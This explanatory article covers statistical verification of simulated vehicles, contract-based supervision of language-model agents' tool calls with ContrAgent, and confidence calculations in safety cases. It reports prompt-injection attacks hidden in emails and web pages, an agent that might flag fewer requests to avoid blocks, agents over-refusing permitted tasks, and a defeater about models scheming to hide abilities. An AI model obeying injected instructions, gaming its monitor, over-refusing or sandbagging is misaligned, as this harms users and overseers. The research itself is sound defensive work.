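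| System | Scenes covered by proof | Lower limit when testing all scenes | Lower limit when testing only the rest | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 35% | 91.55% | 94.59% | 99.8% |
| Drone | 53% | 99.61% | 99.81% | 99.9% |

The 94.59% figure for the car combines a limit of 95.59% for its distance readings with an assumed 99% for its brakes. Lean proofs cover the braking program and the step from the separate contracts to the claim that the car keeps its distance.

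The drone's result improved because the second analysis counted more successes. If all of n independent runs succeed, the lower limit on the probability of success at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/n). Testing every scene allowed 1,752 runs, all successful, which gives 99.61%. The second analysis simulated 1,738 scenes and counted another 1,980 as proved successes, and the total of 3,718 gives 99.81%.

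The improvement for the car is harder to interpret. Both analyses estimate the same success rate if the simulated sensors meet their specifications. But the distance readings failed in 220 of 3,594 valid runs (6.1%) in the first analysis and in 197 of 5,519 (3.6%) in the second, including the proved scenes. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The simulated sensors may sometimes have missed their specifications in scenes that the second analysis did not simulate.

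Neither example contains a trained network that processes images. The simulated camera system returns the true distance plus random noise, and the results apply only to the simulation. Vin and colleagues leave a larger industrial example and the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

The researchers spent a long time writing the Lean proofs for the car by hand, whereas Claude Code wrote those for the drone in a few minutes. ScenicProver generates the statements to prove and Lean checks every proof, which reduces the risk of using an AI system to write them.

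### Multiplying confidence levels

The 99.8% confidence for the car is the product of two 99.9% confidence levels. Vin and colleagues justify the multiplication by assuming that all verification runs are independent, so that an error in one limit does not make an error in another more or less likely.

Without assuming independence, two limits that each have 95% confidence are only guaranteed to hold together with 90% confidence. Each limit is wrong in at most 5% of repetitions of its tests, so if the two are never wrong in the same repetition, at least one is wrong in up to 10%. Independence would raise the joint confidence only slightly, to 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%, but it matters more when there are more limits. With 20 limits at 95% confidence each, independence gives a joint confidence of about 36%, while the guarantee without it is zero.

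Separate sets of tests can give independent limits on two components' failure rates, even though the components may fail together whenever it rains. ScenicProver, however, can use one simulated run as evidence for several contracts. An unusually easy set of runs could then make several failure-rate limits too low at once, so a team that reuses runs should add the limits' probabilities of error instead of multiplying their confidence levels.

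### Contracts over an agent's tool calls

A language-model agent affects the outside world through tool calls, such as a call that pays a refund. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, a program that checks these calls against contracts. The contracts are built from conditions that ordinary code can test, such as "the agent calls the refund tool", "the amount is at most 42 dollars" or "the caller has permission". The words "always", "next", "eventually" and "until" connect conditions at different times.

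An assumption can cover only things outside the agent's control, such as tool results and permissions. For example, a contract may assume that the policy service supplies valid authorisations, and guarantee that the agent pays only refunds within the authorised limit. If something goes wrong, the program can then report whether the service or the agent was at fault.

In one ContrAgent example, the agent needs approval before paying a refund, and no refund may exceed 42 dollars. If the agent has approval but tries to pay 50 dollars, ContrAgent blocks the call. The agent can still fulfil a duty such as "confirm every refund" later, so ContrAgent reminds it of unfinished duties at the end of the session and records a violation if it still doesn't fulfil them.

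A language model helps write the contracts from policy documents, and people review them. Before using the contracts, ContrAgent also looks for minimal conflicting sets among them.

The shop could use a contract that bars the agent from making a payment on a flagged request until a person approves. If ContrAgent enforces this and monitors every payment, "if d then not p" has no exceptions. An unapproved fraudulent payment is then possible only when the agent fails to flag the fraud, which happens in at most 2% of all requests, so the limit falls from 6% to 2% and the shop no longer needs the other two premises. But the 2% describes the agent without this contract. An agent that learns during a session that flagging blocks payments might flag fewer requests, so the shop should measure the rate again. The shop cannot enforce "if f then d" in the same way, because no tool call shows whether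 a request is fraudulent.

### Results for agent contracts

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks with written procedures that permit some tasks and forbid others. The agent ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on 40 tasks in each of seven areas.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
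| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| Contracts | 90% | 98% |

Putting the procedure in the prompt made the agent refuse many permitted tasks, especially under long procedures. With ten or more constraints, it completed only 18% of permitted tasks. On a weaker model, prompting blocked 45% of forbidden tasks. The contracts still blocked 98%, because their verdicts do not depend on the agent's model. The weaker agent was less capable, however, so it completed fewer permitted tasks with contracts (68%).

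Contracts missed more in recorded runs of 23 models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. They detected about 75% of the unsafe runs and missed the rest mainly because the contract library did not cover them. They rarely raised false alarms, with a rate below 1% for 19 of the models.

The researchers also replayed attacks from AgentDojo, in which an email or a web page contains hidden instructions for the agent. Contracts reduced the share of successful attacks on 22 models from 18.0% to 5.3%. The test favoured the contracts because they used the benchmark's own reference solutions to decide which recipients were legitimate. Contracts learned from the attacks reduced the share to 1.7%, but the researchers tested them on those same attacks. Most of the remaining successful attacks involved no harmful tool call. In some, for instance, the agent put the attacker's text in its own reply.

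Checking tool calls can also reveal violations that an outcome-based score misses. On τ²-bench, the successor of τ-bench, Claude 3.7 reached the correct final result in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the area. It succeeded on none when it also had to follow every checkable rule in all four attempts. Most of the violations broke one rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. With that rule excluded, it succeeded on 19% to 59% of tasks. Claude 3.7 is much older than today's leading models, so these rates may not apply to current agents, but they show how strongly a compliance score can depend on one minor rule.

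Two of the three researchers work at Sponsio Labs, whose software was the starting point for ContrAgent, so an independent test would be valuable. The method supervises each agent separately, and Xiao and colleagues leave composing contracts across several agents to future work. Contracts for several agents would have to allow for the joint failures that Bhardwaj and colleagues measured.

### Safety cases

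A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It divides a main claim into subclaims, divides those further, and supports the lowest-level subclaims with evidence such as test results or proofs. A *sideclaim* states a condition that an inference depends on, for instance that a list of hazards is complete.

A safety case can include subclaims that nobody can test repeatedly, such as "the company will switch the system off if necessary". Assessors can still state their *confidence* in such a claim, meaning how strongly they believe it, as a probability. Confidence is different from an exception rate. For example, an assessor may have 90% confidence that the exception rate is at most 2%.

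Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, calculate confidence in an argument only after checking that it is logically sound and that its authors have dealt with all serious *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt part of it. The right formula then depends on how the subclaims support the main claim. The next table applies different formulas to three subclaims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

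| Relation between the subclaims | Calculation | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|---|
| All necessary, dependence unknown | Add the doubts | at least 55% |
| All necessary and independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| Each applies in a separate, equally likely situation | Take the average | 85% |
| Each is enough alone, dependence unknown | Take the highest confidence | at least 90% |
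| Each is enough alone, independent | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

*Doubt* is 100% minus the confidence, so the doubts here are 10%, 15% and 20%. Depending on how the subclaims are related, these numbers can give an overall confidence anywhere from 55% to 99.7%. If the subclaims build on each other in sequence, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply conditional confidences, as in the earlier test of the refund agent on fraudulent requests.

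In every case, they also multiply the result by the confidence in the sideclaim. In one of their examples, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and automatic analysis gives 90%. If the two methods are independent, their combined confidence is 99.5%. But if the assessors are only 90% sure that the methods are independent and adequate, the combined confidence falls to 89.5%, which is less than testing alone gave.

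Averaging the confidence in each subclaim is correct when exactly one of several situations will occur, such as driving in rain or in dry weather. It is wrong when a system has to control several hazards at once, because every subclaim must then be true, and the probability of that cannot exceed the lowest individual confidence.

### A small safety case for the refund agent

Suppose the shop uses the contract on flagged requests and claims that unapproved fraudulent payments make up at most 2% of all requests. This requires two subclaims:

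- ContrAgent stops every unapproved payment of a flagged request. A proof about its code gives 95% confidence, and testing gives 90%.
- At most 2% of all requests are fraudulent and unflagged. A new test sample gives 95% confidence.

The calculation has three steps:

1. The proof and the tests each support the first subclaim on their own. If their errors are independent, both mislead the shop with a probability of 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%, so the confidence is 99.5%.
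2. The sideclaim is that ContrAgent sees every payment. With 97% confidence in that, the confidence in the first subclaim falls to 96.5%.
3. The main claim needs both subclaims, so we add their doubts of 3.5% and 5%. The confidence in the main claim is at least 91.5%.

If one person wrote both the proof and the tests and misread the shop's rule, both could be wrong for the same reason. Step 1 then gives only 95%, and the final result falls to about 87%.

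Bloomfield and Rushby also describe how to use such a figure to estimate risk. Suppose the shop thinks fraudulent payments could reach 10% of requests if its argument is wrong. The expected share is then at most 0.915 × 2% + 0.085 × 10% = 2.7%, or 3.0% with the lower confidence. The 10% is another guess, but the calculation shows that doubts about the argument can raise the expected share to about a third above the 2% limit.

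More complicated dependence may require a *Bayesian network*, a diagram showing which quantities depend on which, with probabilities for each link. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, a program and the *oracle* that judges its test results both come from the same specification, so a mistake in the specification can cause both an error in the program and a failure to detect it. With the probabilities they chose for illustration, an incorrect program passes its tests 33% of the time. If the team first checks that the specification is easy to test, this falls to 13%, because the oracle is then more likely to be correct.

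### Confidence in a safety case for frontier AI

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried an earlier version of this method on a seven-component fragment of an argument that an advanced AI system poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. For 95% confidence in the fragment's main claim, each component needed about 99.3% confidence, whether they multiplied the confidences or added the doubts. They doubt that anyone could reach such confidence in claims about the future, and a complete safety case would have many more components.

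One claim in the fragment is that the company takes the system offline within seven days of a new kind of attack. This allows one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to switch the system off. The sideclaim is that no delays occur between these steps. The estimated confidences were 48%, 81% and 56%. The doubts add up to 115%, so adding them gives a guaranteed minimum confidence of zero, while multiplying the confidences gives 22%. Bloomfield and Rushby later argued that multiplication is exactly right here, because each step is defined on the condition that the previous ones succeeded.

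Barrett and colleagues also adapted the *Delphi method* as a possible way to obtain the initial estimates. In this method, experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. The experts here were 50 copies of GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024, with roles such as economist or policy analyst. The copies answered for up to five rounds, stopping earlier if their estimates were close together.

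The researchers first tried this on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known. They report that the model's estimates were less extreme than those of the human forecasters and better *calibrated*, meaning that events given a 70% chance, for example, happened closer to 70% of the time. Calibration does not measure how well a forecaster distinguishes events that happen from those that do not. Someone who answers 50% to every question is perfectly calibrated if half the events happen, but gives no information about which ones will.

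They then asked about eight defeaters in the cyberattack argument. Seven received probabilities between 62% and 73%, including 67% for the concern that developers have an incentive not to shut a system down. The eighth, the concern that models scheme to avoid revealing their abilities, received 19%. The answers changed little over ten repetitions, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 percentage points. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* presents this consistency as an advantage, but copies of one model can repeat the same mistake. The researchers suggest that panels of people and language models would do better.

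Specialists are mostly sceptical of quantitative confidence methods. In interviews that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 practitioners had a negative view of these methods and only one had a positive view. That person had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful estimates for the networks.

### Are the numbers justified?

Graydon and Holloway examined 12 methods for calculating confidence and object that nobody has shown the results can be trusted. The methods' designers usually illustrate them with examples instead of testing them in experiments or on historical cases. Graydon and Holloway also found cases where the methods give implausible results. For example, averaging can give high confidence in an argument with 19 strong subclaims and one very weak one, even though the system could be unsafe if the weak subclaim is false.

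Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method would reject this argument before calculating anything, because a very weak subclaim would fail the soundness check. This works for extreme cases, but assessors still have to decide how much confidence is enough to accept a subclaim as true.

The average confidence also depends on how an argument is divided. Two subclaims with confidences of 95% and 50% have an average of 72.5%. If the first is split into ten smaller subclaims, each with 95%, the average rises to 90.9%, although the evidence is the same. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived and expect confidence in the smaller subclaims to be lower. A simpler remedy is to weight each subclaim by its share of the risk, as their general formula does. The ten parts together then have the same weight as the original subclaim, and the average stays at 72.5%.

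Neither reply shows that the initial estimates are right. Bloomfield and Rushby treat confidence as a subjective judgement and recommend the calculations mainly for comparing arguments and finding weak points. They also note that avoiding numbers has risks. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials interpreted "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure. But before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on overly precise risk estimates despite engineers' serious concerns about the seals.

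There is a stronger case for using the confidence estimates to compare options than for relying on the absolute figure. In the refund example, shared errors in the proof and the tests would lower the shop's confidence by more than four percentage points, so a second person should write the tests. That advice would be reasonable even if the initial estimates were somewhat wrong. But a rule that allows the shop to use the agent only above 90% confidence would depend directly on estimates that nobody has checked against outcomes.
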